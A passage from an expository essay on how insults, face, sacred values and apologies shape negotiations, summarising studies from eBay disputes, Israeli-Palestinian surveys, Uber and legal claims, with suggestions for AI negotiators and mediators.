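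Because the questions are about a person's culture, the scores are a poor guide to that person's own motives. Someone may know that the neighbors expect people to avenge insults and still think the custom is ridiculous. The same attitudes can also go with different behavior in different cultures. In Leung and Cohen's experiments, the type of person who behaved most honestly and helpfully in one culture was the type least likely to do so in another.

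Nationality is an even worse guide. When Hale and colleagues grouped countries by their average scores, Poland was grouped with Greece, Mexico and Turkey, while Sweden, represented by only 13 people, was in a group of its own. An AI mediator should go by what a buyer writes, because one that expected an outburst from every Mexican buyer would often be wrong and might well give offense.

### Why it can pay to answer an insult

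Turning down $50 because of an insult looks foolish if the dispute is the only one a person will ever have, but it may make sense for a trader who deals with many customers. Suppose fighting back costs the trader $40, but backing down would encourage five other customers to make false complaints costing $15 each. Fighting back then prevents $75 in losses, provided the other customers hear about it.

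The threat to fight back also has to be believable. Once the insult has happened, retaliation costs money and can't undo it, so a purely calculating person might let it go. *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, an article on revenge and nuclear deterrence, argues that anger makes the threat believable. People take revenge because they expect it to feel good, and potential attackers hold back because they know this. The impulse protects people over a lifetime, even if it sometimes costs them money. That might explain why some participants in the jersey experiment gave up money in an anonymous chat to punish a stranger they would never meet again.

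A reputation for fighting back matters most where nobody else will punish wrongdoers. *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* describes a computer simulation in which honor cultures survived when the authorities were ineffective, even in very harsh environments. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but this one is consistent with the idea that sellers would have less reason to fight over the word "crook" if a marketplace quickly removed false reviews.

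Fighting back isn't always wise even for those with a reputation to protect. Treisman (2004), writing about international relations, argues that the usual presumption against appeasement is far too strong. A state that fights every challenger may have few resources left for the most dangerous one. In the jersey dispute, a buyer who will never use the shop again has almost no reputation with it to defend. An AI negotiator could reasonably ask that buyer what refusing the refund would achieve, then let the buyer decide.

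### A game about backing down

Barry O'Neill used game theory to study honor, face and insults between states in *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999). In his model of face, players have a series of encounters in which one imposes on another, who can resist or defer. Their actions raise or lower each player's face in everyone's eyes. The chapter *Apologies* suggests adding a step in which the offended player can demand an apology and the other can give one.

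Suppose the jersey seller has publicly called the buyer a fraud and now offers a $50 refund without taking the word back. In this example, whose figures are invented, the buyer would lose face worth $70 by accepting the offer, the seller would lose face worth $10 by withdrawing the insult, and any settlement at $50 would save the seller $30 worth of trouble.

| What happens | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
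|---|---|---|
| The buyer accepts and the insult stands | 50 − 70 = −$20 | $30 |
| The buyer walks out | $0 | $0 |
| The seller withdraws the insult and the buyer accepts | $50 | 30 − 10 = $20 |

If the seller cannot withdraw the insult, accepting is worth −$20 to the buyer and leaving is worth $0, so the buyer walks out. If the seller can withdraw it, the seller sees that the buyer would then accept, leaving the seller with $20 instead of nothing. The seller therefore withdraws the insult, and they settle at the same $50. A refund of more than $70 would also have won the buyer over, but it would have left the seller with less than $10.

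This solution fails if the seller would give up more than $30 to avoid losing face by taking back the insult. Both sides would then rather lose the deal than back down in public, even though the refund suits them both.

O'Neill gives a real case in which the form of an apology mattered. In 1914 Mexican soldiers briefly detained several American sailors at Tampico. Mexico's president, Victoriano Huerta, was ready to apologize in words, but the United States also demanded a 21-gun salute to its flag, and Huerta balked. The standoff led to a battle that killed several hundred people and to the American occupation of Veracruz.

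Face and honor can also conflict. According to O'Neill, people who admit a fault lose face, but their honor requires them to admit it if they were wrong. If they believe they did nothing wrong, honor requires them to refuse, however useful an apology would be. The buyer in the failed jersey dialogue refused to apologize for that reason. An AI negotiating for the buyer would have misunderstood its principal if it had treated the apology as a concession that gave up nothing.

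### The wording of real disputes

In *Sticks and Stones* (2007), Jeanne Brett, Mara Olekalns and colleagues studied 386 disputes between eBay buyers and sellers to learn whether wording that affirmed or attacked the other side's face affected the chance of a settlement. They used an event history model, which estimates how each feature of a dispute changes its chance of settling at any given time.

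Disputes were more likely to settle when someone explained what had caused the problem, for example that a parcel was late because the courier had lost it. Brett and colleagues count this as affirming face because it treats the other side as someone who deserves an explanation. Disputes were less likely to settle when someone expressed negative emotions or gave commands, such as "Refund me today." These patterns held after the researchers controlled for negative feedback posted on the site and for whether the buyer or the seller had filed the complaint.

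*The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) had already found that expressing anger in online mediation made a resolution less likely, partly because it drew an angry reply. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

Unlike the KODIS participants, the eBay traders had their own money and reputations at stake. But they chose their own words, and those with the most to lose may have been both angrier and harder to satisfy. An AI that toned down every message might therefore raise the settlement rate by less than these correlations suggest.

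### Honor and reasoning in the United States and Egypt

*Culture and Getting to Yes* (Gelfand, Severance and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the same kind of language helps people reach good agreements in the United States and Egypt. Members of the public negotiated in same-sex pairs for up to an hour. One person represented the developer of a planned shopping mall, and the other represented a large store that might move in. The store wanted the right to sublet its space in case the market changed, but the developer wanted to control which shops came into the mall.

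The pairs could satisfy both sides by finding a compromise. For example, some agreed that the store could sublet up to 30% of its space if it proved financial hardship. Two raters scored each agreement from 1 to 7 for how well it met both sides' interests, without knowing which country it came from.

The researchers then counted rational and honor-related words in the transcripts of 35 American and 29 Egyptian pairs, after translating the Egyptian ones into English. Rational words included "because," "think" and "solution." For honor, they built a new dictionary of words about moral integrity ("honest," "trust") and protecting one's standing ("reputation," "strong," "protect"). The table gives the correlation between each kind of language and the quality of the agreement.

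| Kind of language | United States | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | +0.38 | −0.37 |
| Moral integrity | +0.01 | +0.36 |
| Protecting honor | −0.27 | +0.24 |

Rational language was associated with better agreements in the United States and worse ones in Egypt. Gelfand and colleagues argue that negotiators in an honor culture need to show that they are trustworthy and worthy of respect before they can work on the economic problem together, and that a purely factual manner can seem cold.

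The samples are small, and only the two figures for rational language were statistically significant on their own. With 29 pairs, the Egyptian correlation could plausibly range from strongly negative (about −0.65) to almost zero. The honor dictionary also counts words such as "limit" and "restrict," which people would use anyway when discussing limits on subletting. This can't fully explain the results, because those words would then have gone with better agreements in the United States too. Every pair reached an agreement, so the experiment provides no evidence about what makes people walk out.

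The averages also hide a large difference within Egypt. American agreements scored 4.20 on average and Egyptian ones 2.40, but Egyptian men averaged 3.75 and Egyptian women 1.13. The gap between men and women in Egypt was wider than the gap between the two countries. (The results for language held when the researchers controlled for gender.)

Giving reasons helped traders on eBay, but words about reasons went with worse agreements in Egypt. Both findings could be right. A seller who explains why a parcel was late is answering a doubt about their honesty, which should matter in an honor culture too, whereas a negotiator who argues for a subletting clause is only making a case for what they want. The safer lesson for an AI negotiator is to explain anything that might look like bad faith, without assuming that more argument will always help.

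### Letting both sides back down

Neutral wording is the simplest way for an AI agent to protect face, and the eBay studies give some support for it. "The jersey did not match the order" describes the same problem as "You sent the wrong jersey" without accusing anyone. An agent can write its own messages this way, but a mediator should have the parties' permission to rewrite theirs, because removing the word "liar" also hides how angry the sender is.

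Tactful wording doesn't help with the problem of who gives way first. In an article on mediating disputes over honor, O'Neill points out that someone who offers a concession in a negotiation purely over interests loses nothing if the other side refuses. But when honor is at stake, the offer itself shows a willingness to compromise it.

Suppose that a settlement is worth $20 to each side, and that making an offer which the other side rejects costs $40 in honor. A party who sees a 50% chance of acceptance can expect an average result of

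0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 40 = −$10

from making the offer. If both sides reason this way, neither makes an offer, even if both would have accepted one.

A mediator can change this calculation by asking each side privately whether it would accept a compromise, and announcing the answers only if both say yes. A side then loses nothing if the attempt fails, so saying yes is worth $10 on average. O'Neill discusses a version of this by Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics, in which the mediator reveals the two sides' positions only when they become compatible. The mediator can also propose a compromise that neither side would propose itself, and hide which side accepted first. Simultaneous concessions work similarly, because if both reviews come down at the same moment, neither the buyer nor the seller has given in first.

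Experiments support having a third party propose the compromise. Dean Pruitt and Douglas Johnson, in *Mediation as an Aid to Face Saving in Negotiation* (1970), found that people made larger concessions when a mediator suggested one. Those who conceded without a mediator tended to see themselves as weak, but those who conceded at the mediator's suggestion did not.

A proposal may also get a fairer hearing if it doesn't come from the opponent. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995), Lee Ross describes a survey in which Americans judged a plan for nuclear arms reductions. Among those told it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 44% reacted favorably, compared with 80% of those told it came from neutral analysts and 90% of those told it came from President Ronald Reagan. The survey shows distrust of an opponent's ideas more than concern for face, but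 a mediator's proposal would help with both.

The case for private offers and simultaneous concessions rests more on theory. Private offers also have a weakness that the calculation leaves out. A party can reject a compromise it would otherwise have accepted, hoping the mediator will suggest a better one.

### Western habits in language models

To write tactfully, an AI agent needs to know what its reader will find tactful. Language models learn from text that over-represents English speakers, and several studies have found Western leanings in what they write. Yan Tao, Olga Viberg and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five versions of GPT in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). The answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as a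 person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to those of people there for 71% to 81% of countries.

These leanings can affect what people write with a model's help. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States did short writing tasks, with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. An AI that drafts a complaint for an Indian customer might similarly make it blunter or less deferential than the customer intended.

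The language of the conversation matters too. *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang, 2025) found that GPT's answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese than in English. So an AI mediator that works with one party in Chinese and the other in English may treat them differently, even with the same instructions.

None of these three studies involved negotiation, but the KODIS corpus provides closer evidence. Hale and colleagues built a statistical model on disputes between Americans, using GPT-4o's emotion scores to predict how people felt about the result, the process, their partner and themselves. The model explained about 24% of the variation in those feelings among other pairs of Americans and 19% among British pairs, but only 14% among Mexican pairs and 5% among South African pairs.

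Hale and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4o misread the emotions in the Mexican and South African messages or whether the same emotions had different effects there. They recommend having people from those cultures label the messages too. An AI mediator would need to read emotions more accurately if those labels disagreed with GPT-4o's, or a different model of what anger leads to in each country if they agreed.

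## Sacred values and symbolic concessions

An insult can make people reject a good offer, and the offer itself can be insulting. Suppose the jersey seller offers an extra $20 if the buyer deletes the bad review. A buyer who mainly wants money may be pleased, but one who wrote the review to warn other customers may see the $20 as a bribe.

A sacred value is something a person refuses to trade for any material benefit. It need not be religious, and many people feel this way about their children or their country. Researchers call an exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge such exchanges, including a trade in human body parts. People were angrier about these than about routine purchases, such as paying someone to clean a house, and more willing to cut off contact with anyone who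 would allow such exchanges.

### Three versions of a peace deal

Most of the early experiments gave American students imaginary cases. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead asked people about the central issues of a conflict they were living through. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

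Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises. The researchers identified who held an issue sacred by asking whether any benefit to the participants' people, however great, could justify giving way on it. They classed those who said no as absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

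The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise. The second added a material incentive. The third added a symbolic concession, such as recognition or an apology, that brings no material benefit. One set for the settlers read as follows ("Judea and Samaria" means the West Bank):

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
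| Compromise alone | "Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria" and absorb no refugees. There would be a Jewish state and a Palestinian state. |
| With money | The same, and the United States "would give Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years." |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and Palestinians "would give up any claims to their right of return," which the text called sacred to them. |

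The first version already kept all refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinian concession in the third made no practical difference. In other sets, Israel apologized for wrongs done to the Palestinians, or the deal offered a life free of violence instead of money as the incentive.

### How people reacted

The material incentive reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred, but increased both among those who did.

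Symbolic concessions calmed the absolutists. Among students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust (an odds ratio of about 0.52). If one student in five would otherwise have reacted that way, about one in nine would with the concession. The odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack fell by the same factor, and the odds that a settler would strongly support violence fell to a quarter.

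Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so the concessions probably did not succeed by making peace seem more likely. In *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, a review of the team's research, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) also report that the concessions had no material value to participants in a separate test. They suggest that people felt less humiliated by a compromise when the other side had also given up something sacred.

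These experiments measured how strongly people opposed a deal, and a milder reaction does not mean that anyone would have accepted it. The deals were also hypothetical, so participants could express outrage without giving up any money. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes a more realistic test, although it was also a survey. Just before Israel evacuated its settlements in Gaza, the team asked settlers about the compensation the government was then offering, and the settlers fiercely rejected it.

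The statistics hold up fairly well. Ginges and colleagues mostly used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily, but most of their results would also pass the stricter two-tailed test. The weakest result is the fall in settlers' average support for violence after a symbolic concession, which narrowly missed the usual threshold even on the easier test. The students' anger subsided, but the researchers report no fall in their support for violence.

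### Replications in other conflicts

Material incentives also backfired in studies elsewhere. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which students at Indonesian religious schools became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when offered a material incentive. Ginges and colleagues list similar results from India, among Muslims over Kashmir and among Hindus over the Babri Mosque, a site that both religions claim. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports the same effect among Iranians who held their country's nuclear program sacred, although the program was fairly new. Each of these studies had at least one author from the 2007 experiments, so none is an independent replication.

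A larger Iranian study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), gave mixed results. It recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked some about nuclear energy and others about nuclear weapons. Participants chose one of four answers about ending the program, from "this definitely needs to happen" to a refusal "no matter how great the benefits are." About one in seven chose the absolute refusal. All participants then read a deal in which both Iran and Israel gave up their programs. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another threatened more sanctions if Iran refused.

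Among those who held nuclear energy sacred, the money and the threat both backfired. The researchers combined the two versions because reactions to them were so similar. Predicted anger clearly rose, but the fall in approval was significant only in a one-tailed test. Neither version backfired among those who held nuclear weapons sacred. That group included only 75 absolutists, split among three versions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result means that a person can refuse every trade in a questionnaire and yet not be offended by an offer of money.

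In the earlier study, Israelis and Palestinians who did not hold an issue sacred became less hostile when the deal included an incentive, but in the Iranian study, participants who did not hold the issue sacred reacted about the same to all three versions. An AI negotiator should therefore not assume that extra money will please even people with no sacred value at stake.

Brain scans provide some indirect support for the idea that people reason differently about sacred values. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review, describes two studies in which people considered whether they would fight and die for various values. They showed less activity in parts of the frontal lobes when the value was sacred, which may mean they were weighing costs and benefits less. Both studies recruited people with extreme views, so the results may not apply to an ordinary customer or a divorcing parent.

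### Are sacred values only "pseudosacred"?

Skeptics argue that many of these values are "pseudosacred": people call them absolute but compromise on them when the stakes are high enough. No government spends its whole budget on saving lives, even if its leaders say life is priceless. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people became more willing to trade off such values after thinking of cases where the benefits would outweigh the harms.

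*The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) tested the skeptics' view with 212 graduate business students. In each pair, one student represented a lumber company that had bought the right to cut down four groves, and the other represented a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. They negotiated over how many groves the company would harvest, how it would harvest them, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor for the tribe.

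Before the talks, half the pairs wrote as passionately as they could about their principles, and half wrote about their general approach. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. Some pairs learned that each side had a 25% chance of losing in court, which gave both a strong alternative to a deal, while others learned that the chance was 75%.

| Alternative to a deal | Impasse after writing about principles | Impasse after writing about approach |
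|---|---|---|
| Strong | 21% | 4% |
| Weak | 0% | 8% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it reflects about five failed pairs against one. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people stand on principle when they have good alternatives to a deal. They suggest asking parties to appraise those alternatives more realistically, which an AI adviser could do in private.

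But the students had no sacred land of their own to lose, and their instructions assigned points to the tribe's. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove the company cleared and gained 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities made up for one grove. The tribe scored higher by letting the company selectively harvest all four groves in return for four facilities than by going to court, even with a strong case. A student who accepted such a deal was following the instructions, and we can learn little from that choice about people who would refuse to use the score sheet.

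*Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes the Lakota Sioux's refusal of hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the United States has claimed since 1877. The Lakota are poor, but they say the land is part of who they are as a people. Atran and Axelrod object to the explanation that the Lakota are simply holding out for something they value more than the money, such as the land itself or their standing as a people. They argue that anyone can explain a refusal this way after the fact, and that the explanation predicts nothing.

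Both sides could be right about different people. Some who call a value sacred are bluffing, some would give way under enough pressure, and some would not give way at all. For an AI negotiator, believing a bluffer is the less serious mistake. It may delay a cheap deal, whereas offering money to someone who is sincere may destroy the chance of any deal.

### Why one score cannot represent these reactions

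Many automated negotiators judge an offer by adding up the values of its terms, as with the 100 points that KODIS participants divided among their issues. This method cannot represent the absolutists' reactions.

Suppose an AI scores a settler's loss of the land at −80 points, peace at +30 and the American subsidy at +10 (these figures are invented). It scores the Palestinian concession at 0, because the concession changes nothing material.

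| Deal | Score | Absolutists' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Land for peace | −80 + 30 = −50 | Opposed |
| With the subsidy | −80 + 30 + 10 = −40 | More opposed |
| With the symbolic concession | −80 + 30 + 0 = −50 | Less opposed |

Counting the concession as a benefit worth, say, 15 points would correct the last row but not the second, which is wrong for any positive value of money. If the AI makes the value of money negative, it will predict that the settler would also object to an unconditional subsidy, which is hard to believe. If it gives the land infinite value, all three deals will score minus infinity, and the AI could not explain why one caused more anger than another.

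Defenders of additive scoring might answer that anger at an offer is different from a preference about outcomes. If the settler had to leave anyway, they might prefer to leave with the subsidy and still be furious with whoever proposed the exchange. The experiments don't rule this out, because nobody had to choose. But a negotiator has to make offers to reach an outcome, so it needs to predict the anger as well.

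### Three possible repairs

One fix is to add a penalty for the insult. In the example, the AI could subtract 2.5 points for every point of money offered in exchange for something sacred. The deal with the subsidy would then score −50 + 10 − 25 = −65, below the −50 for the deal without it. For a settler who doesn't hold the land sacred, the penalty would be zero and the score would remain −40.

This fits both groups, but nobody knows how large the penalty should be or whether it should keep growing with the sum. The peace-deal experiments compared an incentive with no incentive, not small incentives with large ones for the same deal. In the closest evidence, a 2005 survey, Ginges and colleagues asked Palestinians whether a suicide bomber's family should receive compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. People found larger sums less acceptable. But those sums were compensation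 for a death, and a peace deal might work differently.

Another repair is a rule that screens out any proposal to exchange money for something sacred before the AI scores it. The rule is simple and prevents the worst insults, but it is too broad, because it would also block payments that people want once the other side has admitted a wrong. Atran and Axelrod give the example of West German reparations to Israel. In 1951 the new state badly needed money, but it refused to consider any sum from West Germany until the Germans publicly expressed contrition for the murder and suffering of Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged that suffering in a speech. Atran and Axelrod call the speech half-hearted, but it was enough to begin the reconciliation, and reparations followed.

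A third approach handles sacred and material issues separately. The parties first exchange recognition for recognition, or one painful renunciation for another, and then bargain over money, security and borders as usual. *Negotiating the Sacred* (Shapiro, 2019) likewise advises negotiators to separate sacred issues from secular ones. This approach fits the German case, in which Israel had refused to discuss a payment but found it acceptable after the acknowledgment. It also lets an AI keep using additive scores for the material issues, where they work well.

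Some issues are difficult because they involve both sacred and material value. Many settlers consider the West Bank holy, and they also live there. An AI mediator could divide the issue by asking separately about sovereignty, access to holy places and the cost of a new house. Even then, the parties would have to agree that the payment was for the house rather than for giving up holy land.

### What leaders wanted besides recognition

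Atran and Axelrod's team put similar trade-offs to Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007. The leaders reacted much as their publics had, but they saw a symbolic concession only as a condition for serious talks about material issues. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace deal without the right of return. When the interviewer added substantial American aid for rebuilding, Abu Marzouk replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology would be important, "but only as a beginning," because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

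Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, was asked whether he would consider a Palestinian state along the pre-1967 borders if all major Palestinian factions recognized the Jewish people's right to a state. He was open to it, but wanted proof of sincerity, such as changes to Palestinian textbooks, and wanted the border moved so that shoulder-fired missiles could not reach Israel's main airport.

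As Atran notes, the leaders heard the versions one after another, so some of Abu Marzouk's anger may have come from hearing a rejected deal a second time. Leaders also have reasons to posture in front of foreign researchers, and their views may have changed since 2007. Even taken at face value, the interviews aren't evidence that words can replace land or security.

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks negotiators should avoid sacred issues. As Atran summarizes it, moral language makes any compromise look like a betrayal, so the parties should bargain over things they can divide, such as territory and resources. This is good advice when nobody has yet declared an issue sacred. But nearly half of the settlers held the territory itself sacred, so a negotiator who treated it as just another resource would have made the kind of offer that enraged them.

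### Finding a different reading of a sacred value

People rarely abandon a sacred value, but they may change their minds about what it requires, and much of Atran and Axelrod's advice depends on this. In the Second World War, for example, the United States demanded Japan's unconditional surrender, while Japan insisted on preserving its emperor. The Americans made clear that the emperor could keep his title and liberty after an unconditional surrender, so each government could say it had kept its word.

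A party can also postpone a sacred aim without giving it up. David Ben-Gurion accepted a partition of Palestine that left Israel without control of Jerusalem, because that was the way to get a state. Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, offered Israel a renewable ten-year truce that would never amount to recognition. Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security agency, thought such a truce could allow dialogue if it ruled out preparations for war and left later recognition possible. Many other Israelis saw it as a cover for preparing for war.

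Some of the recommended concessions are smaller. Each side can drop claims that its leaders privately know to be false, call the other side by the name it prefers, and avoid blaming a whole people for what one faction did. It can also apologize for what it sincerely regrets, after testing the wording in private. Atran and Axelrod chose their historical examples to illustrate this advice, so the examples don't show how often it fails.

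An AI mediator could draft many possible wordings and try them on each side separately. But if the two sides sign a sentence they understand differently, the one that later feels cheated will have a new grievance and may blame the mediator. So the mediator should tell both sides when it has left a phrase ambiguous on purpose.

A symbolic concession can also be hard for the side that makes it, as an apology would have been for the jersey buyer who felt blameless. Atran and Axelrod point out that most Americans would see little harm in letting Muslim girls wear headscarves in French public schools, while many French people see it as an attack on the equality of citizens. A gesture that is easy for one party may violate another's sacred value, so an AI negotiator should ask its principal before offering a symbolic concession.

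## Apology and acknowledgement, from people and from machines

In the jersey dispute, the symbolic concession is an apology. It is not obvious why an apology should affect the settlement, or why anyone should believe it when the other side plainly wants something in return.

### What an apology takes back

Hieronymi (2001), in *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, argues that a person who resents a wrong believes that the act was wrong, that the wrongdoer can be expected to behave better, and that the victim should not have to put up with such treatment. Giving up any of these beliefs might end the resentment, but it wouldn't be forgiveness. For example, a cheated buyer who decides that all online sellers cheat may stop resenting the seller, but only because they now expect less of sellers.

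The puzzle is how an apology can end resentment while all three beliefs remain true. Hieronymi answers that a resentful victim is protesting a claim that the act still implies. A seller who cheats a buyer, for example, in effect claims that it is acceptable to treat the buyer this way. That claim stands until someone marks the act as wrong, and if nobody else does, the buyer's resentment is the only protest against it. When the seller apologizes sincerely, he withdraws the claim, and the buyer no longer has anything to protest.

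To apologize, the wrongdoer has to admit the act, accept the blame and reject what the act expressed. An excuse instead challenges the belief that the act was wrong. If a seller shows that a warehouse mixed up two parcels, the buyer has less reason to be angry but also less to forgive. Apologizing for the wrong thing doesn't help much either. A seller who accused the buyer of fraud doesn't retract the accusation by apologizing for slow delivery.

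On Hieronymi's account, a wrongdoer cannot settle the matter alone, because the victim has to accept the apology. By accepting it, the victim agrees to live with any damage that nobody can repair, which is one reason people can ask for forgiveness but can hardly demand it. Accepting an apology also doesn't require trust. A buyer can believe that a seller regrets a lie and still never shop there again.

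Hieronymi offers this as a sketch, and notes that punishment, compensation or public condemnation can also mark an act as wrong. That may be why some people accept a refund or a ruling instead of an apology.

### Why a free apology may tell the listener nothing

A seller who wants a bad review removed has a reason to apologize whether or not they regret anything. The economist Benjamin Ho proposed a model of how listeners might tell whether an apology is sincere. In this model, an apology signals that the wrongdoer is worth dealing with again, but it is informative only if the wrongdoer gives something up to make it. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) used the model to design an experiment in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*.

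Suppose a shop has let a customer down, and the customer can't tell whether the shop is careful but unlucky or careless. If the customer stays, a careful shop will earn another $20 from them, but a careless shop will earn only $4 because its next mistake will drive them away. When apologizing is free, both kinds of shop do it, and the customer learns nothing. When a convincing apology has to include a $5 coupon, the careful shop still gains $15 by apologizing, while the careless shop would lose $1. Only the careful shop apologizes, so the customer can infer from the apology that the shop is careful.

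An apology can put the person or company giving it at risk, even when it comes with no offer of money. Admitting fault can invite a lawsuit, and promising to do better gives the customer a stricter standard to apply next time. Apologizing can also mean losing face, which makes an apology hard to give and may make it more convincing for the same reason.

Hieronymi explains what a victim accepts in accepting an apology, while the signaling model explains what might persuade the victim that the apology is sincere. In the signaling model, the coupon could have most of the apology's effect without any words, but a victim who resents an insult may want to hear the other side take it back.

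### An apology against cash on eBay

In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) compared apologies with offers of money among customers who did not know they were in an experiment. They worked with a company that made more than 10,000 sales a month on eBay's German site. Between November 2007 and April 2008, 632 of its customers left a neutral or negative rating. The company asked each of them to withdraw it, and the researchers randomly chose whether the request came with an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5. The average purchase cost €23.20, so €5 was a substantial sum.

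Of the customers who received the apology, 44.8% withdrew their rating, compared with 19.3% of those offered €2.50 and 22.9% of those offered €5. Customers who had paid more were less willing to take the money, but the apology worked about equally well whatever they had paid.

This result seems to refute the signaling model, because the apology cost the company nothing and its motive was obvious. But Abeler and colleagues had no group that received the request without an apology or money, so part of the result may be due to the cash offers putting people off, perhaps because they looked like bribes. No group received both the apology and the money.

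The message was also not an apology in Hieronymi's sense, because the researchers deliberately left out any admission of guilt. In their example, the company says it is very sorry about a late delivery but excuses itself by explaining that the manufacturer had sent the wrong goods and that the company had no direct influence over the delay. In Brett and colleagues' study of eBay disputes, explanations were also associated with more settlements, so the explanation may have persuaded customers at least as much as the word "sorry."

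### Late rides and repeated apologies

Halperin and colleagues ran a much larger test on Uber, with 1.5 million American riders in 2017. Riders entered the experiment after a trip that ended much later than the app had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour later, Uber emailed some of them one of three messages. A basic apology began, "Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated." Another admitted that the estimate was off, and a third said that Uber was working hard to give reliable arrival times. Half of the riders, including some who got no apology, received a $5 coupon. The researchers then tracked everyone's spending for 84 days.

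The coupon alone raised spending over the next week by about 1.5%, even after subtracting what it cost Uber. Coupons with an apology raised spending by 0.8% to 1.5%, so the apology added nothing. Apologies without a coupon had no clear effect in the first week, and their estimated effect was slightly negative by the end. Halperin and colleagues estimate that a very late ride normally cuts a rider's later spending by 5% to 10%, so even the best response recovered only part of the loss.

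Some riders had more late trips, and the researchers randomly varied whether they received further apologies. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. After a third late ride, people who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had received only two. Halperin and colleagues suggest that riders take an apology as a promise that the problem was exceptional, and think worse of a company that keeps breaking that promise.

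Three of the four authors worked for Uber at the time, although their contract did not let the company review the paper in advance. A bigger limitation is that riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so most people in the apology groups may never have read the apology. The experiment also has little to do with grievance. Riders stuck in traffic may be annoyed with Uber without feeling that anyone wronged them, and Hieronymi points out that people don't resent accidents.

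Halperin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons why words worked so much better on eBay. Customers can withdraw a rating at almost no cost, but they have to pay for another Uber ride. The eBay seller also offered cash in exchange for a favor, while Uber gave its coupon as a gift. The second reason matters more for negotiation, because a settlement offer is usually an exchange. For money to serve as amends, an AI negotiator might have its principal pay what is clearly owed first, and ask the customer to withdraw the review afterwards.

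### Full and partial apologies in a legal claim

Apologies can prevent or provoke lawsuits, and they affect how civil cases settle, according to a review by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt (2024, in *Apologies, Remorse, and Amends*). In an earlier experiment, Robbennolt asked university employees to imagine that a cyclist from their neighborhood had hit them while they were walking. In the scenario, the cyclist had been riding too fast and reaching for a water bottle. The pedestrian had a broken arm that needed surgery, and the cyclist offered to cover out-of-pocket costs.

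Some participants read that the cyclist had not apologized. Others received a partial apology that expressed only sympathy: "I am so sorry that you were hurt." A third group received a full apology, in which the cyclist also said the accident was "all my fault" and admitted going too fast without looking. The financial offer was the same in every case.

| What the cyclist said | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
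|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sympathy and responsibility | 73% | 14% | 14% |

People who received the full apology were less angry and thought the cyclist more likely to be careful in future. They also thought the same payment made up for their injuries better, rating it an average of 3.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.52 without an apology. The apology seems to have changed what the money meant to them. Sympathy alone improved none of these ratings and mostly left people undecided.

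Each row of the table represents only about 20 people, and the difference in acceptance between a full apology and none narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In a second experiment with 361 people, Robbennolt varied how badly the cyclist had hurt the victim and how clear the fault was. Full apologies again improved people's view of the cyclist, but this time no kind of apology significantly affected whether they would settle. People who heard only sympathy judged the cyclist more responsible, and their own injuries more severe, than those who heard no apology. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that in a later survey of more than 550 people, apologies generally lowered what people asked for.

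The evidence that a full apology softens people's judgments is stronger than the evidence that it leads them to sign an agreement. The first experiment doesn't show whether accepting responsibility would have worked on its own, because everyone who heard the cyclist accept responsibility also heard the cyclist say sorry.

### Hospitals that admit mistakes, and laws that protect apologies

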